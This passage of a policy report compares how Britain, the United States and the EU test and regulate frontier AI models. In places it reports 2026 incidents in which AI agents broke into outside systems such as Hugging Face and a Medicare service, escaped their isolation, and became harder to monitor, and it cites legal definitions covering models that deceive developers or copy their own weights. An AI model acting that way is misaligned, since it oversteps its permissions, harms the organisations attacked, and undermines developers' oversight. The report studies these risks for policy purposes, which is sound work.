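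Relying on one laboratory also means that a pause there can interrupt Britain's testing. After the July incident, the AI Security Institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most evaluation work by 1 October, after tightening its security, according to its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Pausing was the responsible decision, but for about two months Britain could not run the tests from which ministers would learn most about new hacking abilities. Partner institutes could fill part of such a gap if they had access to the same models.

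### Advice without the power to block

The institute can tell ministers that a model is dangerous, but neither the institute nor ministers have a dedicated legal power to stop its release. Byrne's committee wants the government to be able to restrict or halt deployment. Narayan relied on persuasion in his October speech, telling developers, "if you cannot adequately control the risks, do not release the system."

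In the same speech he compared the present with 1833, when Parliament created a factory inspectorate because earlier laws against child labour had achieved little without anyone to enforce them. It started with four inspectors for thousands of mills. The comparison supports his argument that the state needs expertise as well as laws. But the factory inspectors had a legal right to enter the mills, whereas Britain has built up the institute's expertise first and left comparable powers for later.

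Keeping the institute out of regulation has some advantages. Developers may speak more freely to scientists who cannot fine them, and researchers can report an uncertain finding without triggering a ban. Parliament could preserve these advantages by giving ministers or a separate regulator the power to block a release, with the institute supplying the evidence. The regulator would need its own staff who understood the tests, or it would just approve whatever the institute recommended.

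On 7 September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that a meeting it had requested in July was still unconfirmed after almost two months. Institute staff gave evidence in October, when the committee opened its inquiry into AI security risks and also heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic. In a September letter to Byrne, Narayan (2026) wrote that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration", but did not commit to a law on access or a power to halt deployment.

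## Government testing and voluntary commitments in the United States

No American company has to let the federal government test its frontier models, just as no company has to let Britain's institute do so. Most of the leading developers are American, so Congress could impose duties on them that the British Parliament would struggle to enforce, but it has not. President Donald Trump's administration relies on voluntary testing and on promises from companies, while California and New York have passed laws that make developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

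### From repeal to the AI Action Plan

President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set the first federal rules on testing. Companies developing the largest models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations, had to tell the government about the training and share the results of their own safety tests. The order did not require them to submit a model to government testers or to wait for approval. President Donald Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

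Government testing continued after the repeal because it was based on separate agreements. Under Biden, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, access to major new models before and after release. In June 2025, Commerce turned NIST's AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* called the new body "pro-innovation" and "pro-science".

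The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made CAISI responsible for much of the government's preparation. According to the Institute for Progress, a think tank, the centre's tasks under the plan are to bring frontier AI expertise into government, develop tests and standards, monitor the field continuously and use its findings to shape international standards. The plan placed no new duties on developers. In May 2026, a month after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, CAISI signed testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. It then had arrangements with five leading developers, before the president had ordered any testing.

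### How Executive Order 14409 works

Trump was due to sign an order on frontier models on 21 May but postponed it, saying he disliked "certain aspects". He reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders (Mitchell, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, 2026). In an earlier draft, the government asked for 90 days of access to new models (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026), but the version Trump signed on 2 June reduced this to no more than 30.

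Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up testing in four steps.

1. Security agencies develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyber operations, and set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets the threshold. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects classified networks, decides after consulting other officials.
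3. If the model does meet it, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that organisations such as utilities or banks can use the model to strengthen their defences before it spreads.

Under the order, step 3 lets an agency have a model for up to 30 days before its release to trusted partners. News reports often describe this as a 30-day review before public release, but the public might wait considerably longer. An agency that had the model for only three days would still be within the framework.

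The threshold concerns only cyber abilities. A model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking would not be a covered frontier model. The order also counts time from a planned release, so it does not clearly cover a model that a company keeps for its own research. Several of the 2026 incidents involved such models.

The order contains few rules about what happens to the results. Agencies may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", and they must protect the developer's confidential information. They don't have to publish anything, and no result obliges a company to delay a release or repair a model. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) quotes a sceptic who asked what the government intended to do with a model it received 30 days early. Testers could use the model to find software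 flaws and report them to a clearinghouse, which the order separately tells the Treasury to form so that agencies and companies can coordinate the search for flaws and the distribution of fixes. But the order does not connect early access to the clearinghouse, and the Congressional Research Service noted in July that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for the clearinghouse in its next budget.

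The order gave agencies until 1 August to complete the framework. They finished it in early August but did not publish it. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported complaints from smaller developers and developers of open-weight models, who feared that the government was quietly deciding which companies got a head start. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a coalition's letter asking Trump to release the framework.

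The government has good reasons to keep the tests themselves secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do well or badly on them, and a detailed cyber test is partly a guide to attacking computer systems. Those reasons don't apply to the rules for choosing trusted partners. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors gains a commercial advantage as well as a better defence. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners.

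Liu also objects that the NSA both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its mistakes. She proposes bringing in federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. This would make the tests more independent of industry than of government, since the same defence and security agencies fund much of the centres' work. A second team of specialists would still be an improvement, because it could find technical errors even if it shared the NSA's priorities.

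### How voluntary the testing is

The order expressly rules out using its testing section to create a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to withdraw them. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the public, saying the government had asked it to. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July.

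The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these events show the testing is voluntary "in name only". No company has to submit a model, but each has now seen what the government can do to a company that displeases it. The think tank, a long-standing opponent of Trump, concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. It is more worried that a president who can stop a release without published criteria could use the same power to punish a critic or help a friend. Anthropic was already fighting the Defense Department in court over limits on the military use of its models.

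The argument rests on two cases in one month, which is enough to make a developer cautious but too few to establish a routine. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), from the law firm Ropes & Gray, offers a calmer reading, in which the order is voluntary in form but sets up lasting procedures, including the NSA's classified tests and a government-managed review period. On either reading, a developer cannot tell from the order alone what would happen if it refused to take part. That uncertainty probably increases participation, but it gives companies a reason to please officials as well as to make models safer.

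### CAISI and the security agencies

The order gives the NSA the leading technical role and makes the Commerce Department, acting through NIST, only one of the parties consulted. In practice, the Commerce Department has kept much of the work. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that the department manages the voluntary reviews and that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all put their top models through them.

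The agencies divide the work roughly into classified and unclassified testing. The NSA holds the secret cyber tests and decides which models exceed the threshold. CAISI deals with the companies and runs unclassified tests, including whether models could assist with biological or chemical weapons. Under the May agreements, it can examine models before and after release, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). It also works with outside firms. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a set of test questions meant to help agencies judge a model's chemical risks, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026).

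The Energy Department's national laboratories, which design and maintain the country's nuclear weapons, have no named role in the order's testing. But a presidential memorandum of 5 June on AI for national security directs the energy secretary, the defence secretary, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to help companies secure data centres and advanced AI technology. The Congressional Research Service suggests that this help could include joint testing. Testing AI on nuclear questions would be hard without the laboratories, because few people elsewhere are both able and allowed to judge whether an answer about weapon design is correct.

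CAISI is small and unsettled. Its first director of 2026, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, reportedly lost the post after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and the director of NIST, Arvind Raman, took over temporarily (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). In November, an Associated Press investigation called the centre "tiny" and found that it still had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research (ABC News, 2026, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*). It had published the Kimi K3 assessment with its British counterpart as recently as July.

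By then the centre had another name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, because Trump had told federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), officials had also asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. This arrangement could get an urgent warning to the president faster, but it could also put testers under pressure to soften a finding about a favoured company. Outsiders would struggle to notice, since the centre no longer publishes its work.

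Congress gave CAISI $10 million of the $55 million for NIST's AI work, according to an April letter on the website of Americans for Responsible Innovation. The Institute for Progress puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and considers it far too small for the tasks in the Action Plan. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, thinks the centre needs nearly $100 million a year, according to FedScoop's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has also told Congress that the centre would benefit from more resources.

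More money would solve only part of the problem. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* blames pay caps, slow hiring and rules that make officials sell their investments. Having to sell can be very expensive for an engineer whose savings are mostly shares in an AI company. The institute, which is close to the administration, recommends a special hiring authority for AI experts and a part-time reserve of technologists. It also reports a shortage of secure computers for classified AI work, which matters because the NSA's tests are classified. The June order expanded a hiring scheme for cyber security specialists, but they do not necessarily know how to evaluate AI models.

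The centre also has no statute behind it, so a commerce secretary could abolish it about as easily as one renamed it. In June the House science committee approved Obernolte's bill to put the centre into law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), but both chambers would still have to pass it. The bill's text (House Science Committee, 2026) would let the commerce secretary study whether the centre should become a separate agency within the department. A statute would protect the centre's existence and budget, but not necessarily its independence.

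### The White House accord and its deadlines

On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. The accord includes a promise to stop models from accessing systems in unintended ways. Before the signing, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests.

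*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. First, a company monitors a model's abilities and behaviour during training and use, including the risk that it could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. An internal team then checks that this monitoring works and that staff fix the problems it finds. An outside auditor or evaluator independently checks the same things, and a committee of independent board members receives reports from all three. Banks organise their risk controls in much the same way.

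The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House announced a timetable after meeting the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the commitments. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting.

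A company could meet all of these deadlines without anyone having audited a model, because the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They will also start a month before the standards are due. An auditor normally checks a company against rules that somebody else wrote, but here each company hires the auditor and sets the internal standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of AI safety claims, which still depend on tests by the developer or by evaluators it selects.

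The accord sets no fine, ban or other penalty for a company that misses a deadline. Trump called the agreement "morally binding", and *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) found that the White House had announced no means of enforcing it. According to the accord, it may eventually make sense to turn the commitments into law.

Administration officials think existing law already gives the promises some force. Scott Kupor, a vice-chair of the task force that oversees the accord, argues that outside audits and reports to company boards have serious consequences under securities law. He is partly right, since executives risk being sued for fraud if they assure investors that all is well after an auditor has told the board about a dangerous fault. But securities law only protects investors from being misled, so a company could comply fully by disclosing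 the fault and then release the model anyway, even if it might harm the public. The threat of a lawsuit is also weaker for a company without public shareholders.

*White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force, which the administration calls the Super Intelligence Force, adopted its charter in October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. It has 120 days to make recommendations to the president. Kupor has suggested that the task force may divide AI regulation among several federal agencies. Its members disagree about how much to regulate, so it is unclear whether further policy will follow the accord.

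### What California and New York require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, the same figure as in Biden's order. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

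The act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore covers loss of control as well as misuse, which the federal testing threshold does not.

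Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act borrows most of California's definitions but shortens the 15-day reporting deadline to 72 hours. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, one day after the first deadline under the White House accord.

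| Measure | Whom it covers | Incident reports | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Developers that volunteer a model | None required | None |
| White House accord | Six signatories | To a committee of the company's own board | None |
| SB 53, California | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | To the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
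| RAISE Act, New York | Frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | To a new office in the Department of Financial Services within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |

The fines are tiny compared with these companies' revenue, but SB 53, unlike the accord, makes it illegal for a large developer to break its own published safety plan. The state can enforce this by showing that the company did not do what it promised, without having to know how to make a model safe. However, a company can respond by promising less.

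SB 53 also covers models before release. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The summaries show the state how developers assess risk while models like those in the July incidents are in internal use, though they don't let it test the models.

The reporting duty is much narrower than it sounds. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Apart from injuries and actual catastrophes, the main trigger is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside a test designed to provoke it and must show a materially higher catastrophic risk. In the most widely reported AI incident of the year, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without injuring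 anyone. Lawyers could argue about whether agents that slipped past their isolation had deceived the company, but on a cautious reading, OpenAI did not have to report the incident. An emergency office would want to know about such near misses.

Private litigants have tried to use state law to hold AI developers responsible. Duball describes a class action in San Francisco that accuses OpenAI of violating California's computer-access law in the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs also cite SB 53 to argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse the company, although only the state's attorney general can seek fines under that law.

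Federal law has not displaced either act. The White House has proposed that Congress override state AI laws, and a bipartisan draft bill from June 2026 would suspend some of them temporarily, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). The Justice Department has also joined xAI's lawsuit against a different kind of state law, Colorado's law on discrimination by algorithms. Congress has enacted none of the proposals, and at the end of September Duball described it as being at an impasse. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so SB 53 stands unless Congress overrides it or a court strikes it down. SB 53 does let California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting requirement, but none exists yet.

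### The argument over compulsory testing

Kupor argues that testing should be voluntary because AI changes too fast for legislation. He told Axios that setting fixed rules would mean assuming "a static set of knowledge" and would have unintended consequences. Recent events partly support him. Agencies wrote the testing framework in about two months, and by October the three leading developers had all used it. Congress would not have moved as quickly, since it has argued about AI for years without passing a general law, and a test written into a statute in 2024 would now be far too easy.

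But Congress could require developers to submit their strongest models without writing the tests into law. An agency could set the tests and revise them every month. The better argument for voluntary testing, which also applies in Britain, is that if testing were compulsory, testers might get the models but lose the developers' informal help.

Voluntary testing is harder to sustain when cooperation is expensive. A test costs a company little if the model passes or the weakness is easy to fix, but nobody yet knows what would happen if testers found a serious danger in a model that the company depended on for its next year of revenue. According to company emails that The New York Times described in September, OpenAI executives pressed for faster testing months before the Hugging Face break-in, and the tests went ahead without appropriate security checks. If commercial pressure can weaken a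 company's own precautions, it can presumably also make the company less willing to wait for government testing.

The Congressional Research Service lists other ways a voluntary scheme could fail. A major developer might decline to participate, officials might define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days might be too short to find the danger. A legal duty to participate would address the first problem but not the other two, which depend on the testers' skill.

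Some of the companies that would be subject to mandatory testing now support it. Microsoft, which signed a testing agreement with CAISI in May but is not a party to the September accord, called for mandatory testing in December. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June that includes evaluations for severe risks, outside audits and conditions on what the government buys. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines the blueprint provision by provision. A common duty would appeal to careful developers because they would no longer lose time to competitors that skip the tests. Large companies could also afford it more easily, and the smaller developers who complained about the August framework would have more reason to complain about a compulsory version. Exempting small developers would help them, but a small company's open-weight model can do as much damage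 as a large company's.

The Center for American Progress wants Congress to go beyond testing and give the executive branch an explicit power to restrict a dangerous model temporarily. The government would have to disclose each use of the power, which the company could challenge in court and Congress might be able to overturn. This would give the government clearer authority and the companies better protection than they had in June. Supporters of voluntary testing might reasonably prefer it too, because officials can already stop a release under the present arrangement, with no written conditions for doing so.

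Another proposal, *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, published in November 2026, would sort models by hazard level, as officials sort nuclear facilities, and impose stricter duties on the more dangerous ones. The Energy Department, for example, categorizes its own nuclear sites by how far the harm from an uncontrolled release could reach. A site in the highest category could seriously affect people beyond its boundary, one in the middle category could affect people across the site, and one in the lowest could affect only those close by. Sites in higher categories require more demanding safety analysis. A similar system for AI would spare most models from heavy regulation and concentrate the few available experts on the most dangerous ones.

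The comparison with nuclear sites is weakest when it comes to measuring hazard. An inspector can estimate a site's hazard largely from the kind and quantity of radioactive material there, which stays where it is unless someone moves it. A model's hazard depends on what testers manage to get it to do and on the tools and permissions people give it later. Officials would have put the agent behind the Medicare breach in a low category if they had judged it by its task. Developers can also improve a model after its release, and users can copy an open-weight one indefinitely. Officials would therefore have to reclassify models whenever their abilities or connections changed, which would require many more evaluators than a centre with a budget of $10 million to $15 million can employ.

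## The European Union's legal duties for the largest models

The European Union can legally require developers to give it access to frontier models, whereas American and British officials rely on developers' permission to test them. The EU's AI Act, in force since 2024, applies directly in all 27 member states. National authorities supervise most uses of AI, while the European Commission, the EU's executive, supervises the developers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. Member states therefore rely partly on the Commission to prepare for frontier AI. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has had the power to test models, fine developers and have a model taken off the market.

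### Which models the law covers

The strictest duties apply to a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk". The Future of Life Institute's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces the legal definition of systemic risk. Such a risk is specific to "high-impact capabilities", can spread widely through products that other companies build on the model, and has a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the model's reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, so the threshold rises as these models improve.

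That definition is hard to apply to a model that nobody has tested. The Act therefore presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Engineers usually estimate the number with a short formula:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction, then about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

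A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens needs 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on the same data needs 1.8 × 10^25, which is above the EU's threshold but well below California's threshold of 10^26. With 15 trillion training tokens, a model reaches the EU threshold at about 111 billion parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model would also cross it if trained on 24 trillion tokens, so a model's size alone doesn't determine its legal status.

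A developer can challenge the presumption by arguing that its model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The Commission must publish an up-to-date list of models that pose systemic risk.

Developers of models below the systemic-risk threshold still have some duties. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model generally counts as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Its developer must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Developers of free and open-source models may be exempt from some of these duties, but not from those that apply to models with systemic risk.

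### The Code of Practice and who signed it

Article 55 of the Act lists the duties for these models in a few lines. Independent experts appointed by the Commission spent nine months turning them into detailed commitments in the safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that declines must show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance.

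By August 2025 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral had signed the Code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the European Commission says that most of the relevant providers have signed the Code and are implementing it.

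### From notification to release

A developer must first notify the Commission when it knows it is developing a model with systemic risk. It may do this before training is finished, because it can estimate compute in advance. Under the Code, the developer then has up to four weeks to approve a framework for assessing and reducing the risks, and must approve it at least two weeks before release.

Next comes evaluation. Every signatory must assess four risks:

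- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model makes attacks or accidents with such materials significantly easier or more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for instance by finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits automatically.
- **Harmful manipulation:** someone uses the model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of important decision-makers.

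The Code defines loss of control more broadly than the International AI Safety Report does. Under the Code, a developer that could not reliably stop an agent would have a loss-of-control problem even if engineers eventually stopped the agent.

The developer must include open-ended tests, which look for behaviour nobody predicted. It runs lighter tests throughout a model's life and a full assessment before release. After release, the developer must normally give independent evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot hold back their findings for more than 30 business days.

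To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the developer sets measurable tiers of capability. For biology, one tier might be giving a novice useful laboratory advice, and a higher one might be helping an expert design a new pathogen. At least one tier must be higher than the model has reached, so the developer has to decide in advance what it would do if the model got there. The developer must also leave a safety margin, since tests can understate a model's abilities. If a risk is unacceptable, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again before going further. This rule applies to developing and using a model as well as selling it.

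In this process, as in the White House accord, each company sets its own standard. This weakness is partly offset because the company must justify its standard to a regulator that can demand changes.

The developer must also protect the model from theft. Its security must withstand at least a group comparable to ten experienced hackers with several months, a budget of €1 million and no existing access. It must also guard against insiders, which under the Code include AI models that try to copy their own weights. The rule does not apply to a model that is less capable than one anybody can download, since a criminal would gain little by stealing it.

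Finally, the company sends the AI Office a report with its test results and its reasons for going ahead. The report includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so officials can judge some of the evidence for themselves. It must also explain how the company uses the model to develop or supervise other models, the practice that worried the directors of Britain's AI Security Institute. The company normally updates the report on its most capable models every six months.

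The report is due only when the model goes on sale, and the AI Office can allow another 15 business days if the developer provides a shorter version first. The European system does not require a licence, since the developer does not have to wait for approval, and officials may still be reading the report when the model is already in wide use.

### Deadlines for reporting serious incidents

The Act requires developers of these models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The Code sets deadlines in days, which vary with the harm. Article 73 separately covers high-risk AI systems, which are defined mainly by their use and include software that screens job applicants. *Reporting Timelines (2/10/15 Days)* lists the Article 73 deadlines.

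| Harm | Models with systemic risk (Article 55 and the Code) | High-risk systems (Article 73) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment | 15 days | 15 days |
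| Breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days | 2 days if widespread, otherwise 15 |

One event can fall under both columns. If a hospital's high-risk system ran on a frontier model and a patient died because of a fault in the model, the system's supplier and the model's developer could each have to report the death.

The duties in the columns also apply from different dates. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The adopted version postponed the rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Article 73 depends on those rules, so it has little practical effect until then. The delay does not directly affect the AI Office's powers over general-purpose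 models, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* The duties in the first column have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply.

The five-day deadline matters most for incidents like those of 2026. Unlike California's rule on loss of control, it does not require a death or injury, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face could qualify. OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so a first report would have been due by 25 July. Foo reported in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that, according to Commission officials, both companies had told them about their incidents before the public knew.

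The deadline for reporting an incident starts only when a company becomes aware that its model was involved. In August, Anthropic found an attack that had taken place in January 2026, so a five-day deadline would have run from August. To limit such delays, the Code requires signatories to look for incidents, including in police reports, news stories and research papers. After the first report, signatories must send an update at least every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

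There is no separate deadline for reporting near misses. If a near miss undermines a company's case that a model is safe, the company must revise its report to the AI Office "within a reasonable amount of time". Officials may therefore learn of the near miss too late to warn other developers.

Incident reports go to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities in the EU. Governments outside the EU would not necessarily learn of the incident. If OpenAI had treated the Medicare breach as a reportable incident when the company recorded it in August, the AI Office could have known about it weeks before the Australian government did.

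### The AI Office's powers

In the year before August 2026, the AI Office held what it calls technical compliance dialogues with developers about their safety practices. The European Commission says these remain its preferred first step. If they aren't enough, it can require information, obtain access to a model for testing and order the developer to reduce a risk. Beyond that, it can restrict a model's sale, withdraw the model from the market or recall it.

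Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with €20 billion in turnover could owe up to €600 million, whereas California's maximum is $1 million per violation. A company also risks a fine for refusing to answer a request for information, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models*.

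The EU did not yet have these powers when a dispute arose over access to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos. According to the privacy association IAPP, OpenAI gave the Commission access to a new model while Anthropic was still under pressure to provide Mythos. Anthropic also declined to meet members of the European Parliament and the EU's cyber security agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. A Commission spokesman could only say that the EU would ensure it got access, if needed, once its powers began in August. By June, Anthropic had offered the model to the cyber security agency.

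A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the AI Office. The panel's chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, also co-led the World Internet Conference report. The panel can send a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, or that a model should be under the stricter rules but isn't. The Commission can then investigate. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes two other channels for warnings, a confidential one for whistleblowers and another for companies that build products on someone else's model.

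Some of these powers would be hard to use. A recall works if a model runs on the developer's own servers, but the Commission cannot retrieve an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. Withdrawing a popular model would disrupt the European businesses that rely on it. The Commission also faces political pressure, since most of the leading developers are American and recent EU fines on American technology companies have annoyed President Trump (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks*).

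### First use of the powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after its enforcement powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Developers of models with systemic risk also received questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

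On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes this as the first time the Commission had publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had hacked outside organisations. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both companies had volunteered documents, but that the AI Office considered these insufficient and sent formal requests.

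In November the Commission went on to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new models are becoming technically harder to monitor. In late November it was still gathering information and had not yet used its powers to restrict models and fine developers.

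The investigation may depend on whether the Act covers what happened. The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, and lawyers argue that this exemption applies to the hacking tests. If they are right, most of the 2026 incidents fall into a gap in EU law.

The Commission can reply that the exemption is a weaker defence for models already on sale, and that OpenAI was testing released as well as unreleased models. Article 55 also mentions risks that stem from a model's development, and signatories of the Code accepted that they should manage risks before release. But a voluntary code cannot extend the law, and an internal research model that a company never sells is the hardest case for the Commission. The EU's courts may eventually have to decide. Until they do, a company that objects to a request about its internal tests has a serious legal argument.

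### The limits of counting compute

Training compute is becoming a worse guide to which models are dangerous. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 2.7 × 10^24 operations, about a quarter of the EU's threshold. If its developer has trained it well on outputs from a stronger model, it might be better at hacking than a model that exceeded the threshold two years earlier.

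The threshold in the Act is only a presumption. According to a European Commission explanation, the Commission can also designate a model because of its tested capabilities, number of users, how easily it can scale or the tools it can use. A small model that proved very good at writing exploits could therefore come under the same duties as a large one.

Designation works only if the Commission learns about the model. A developer whose model is below the threshold has no automatic duty to notify the Commission, so officials would depend on their own tests, the scientific panel or a complaint. They would also have to act quickly, because open-weight models are only months behind closed ones at cyber tasks, and designating a model does little once thousands of people have copies.

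The threshold can also cover too many models. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter warned about this in July 2025, in a statement accompanying the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass 10^25 operations within a few years. Many would be far from the frontier. The drafters suggested raising the threshold, giving developers a quick way to contest the presumption, or adding capability measures.

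Raising the threshold would leave more small but capable models below it. The Commission would then have to designate more models individually, which takes more expertise than checking a number. A higher threshold is therefore a good idea only if the AI Office has enough people to look for dangerous models below it.

### Too few experts

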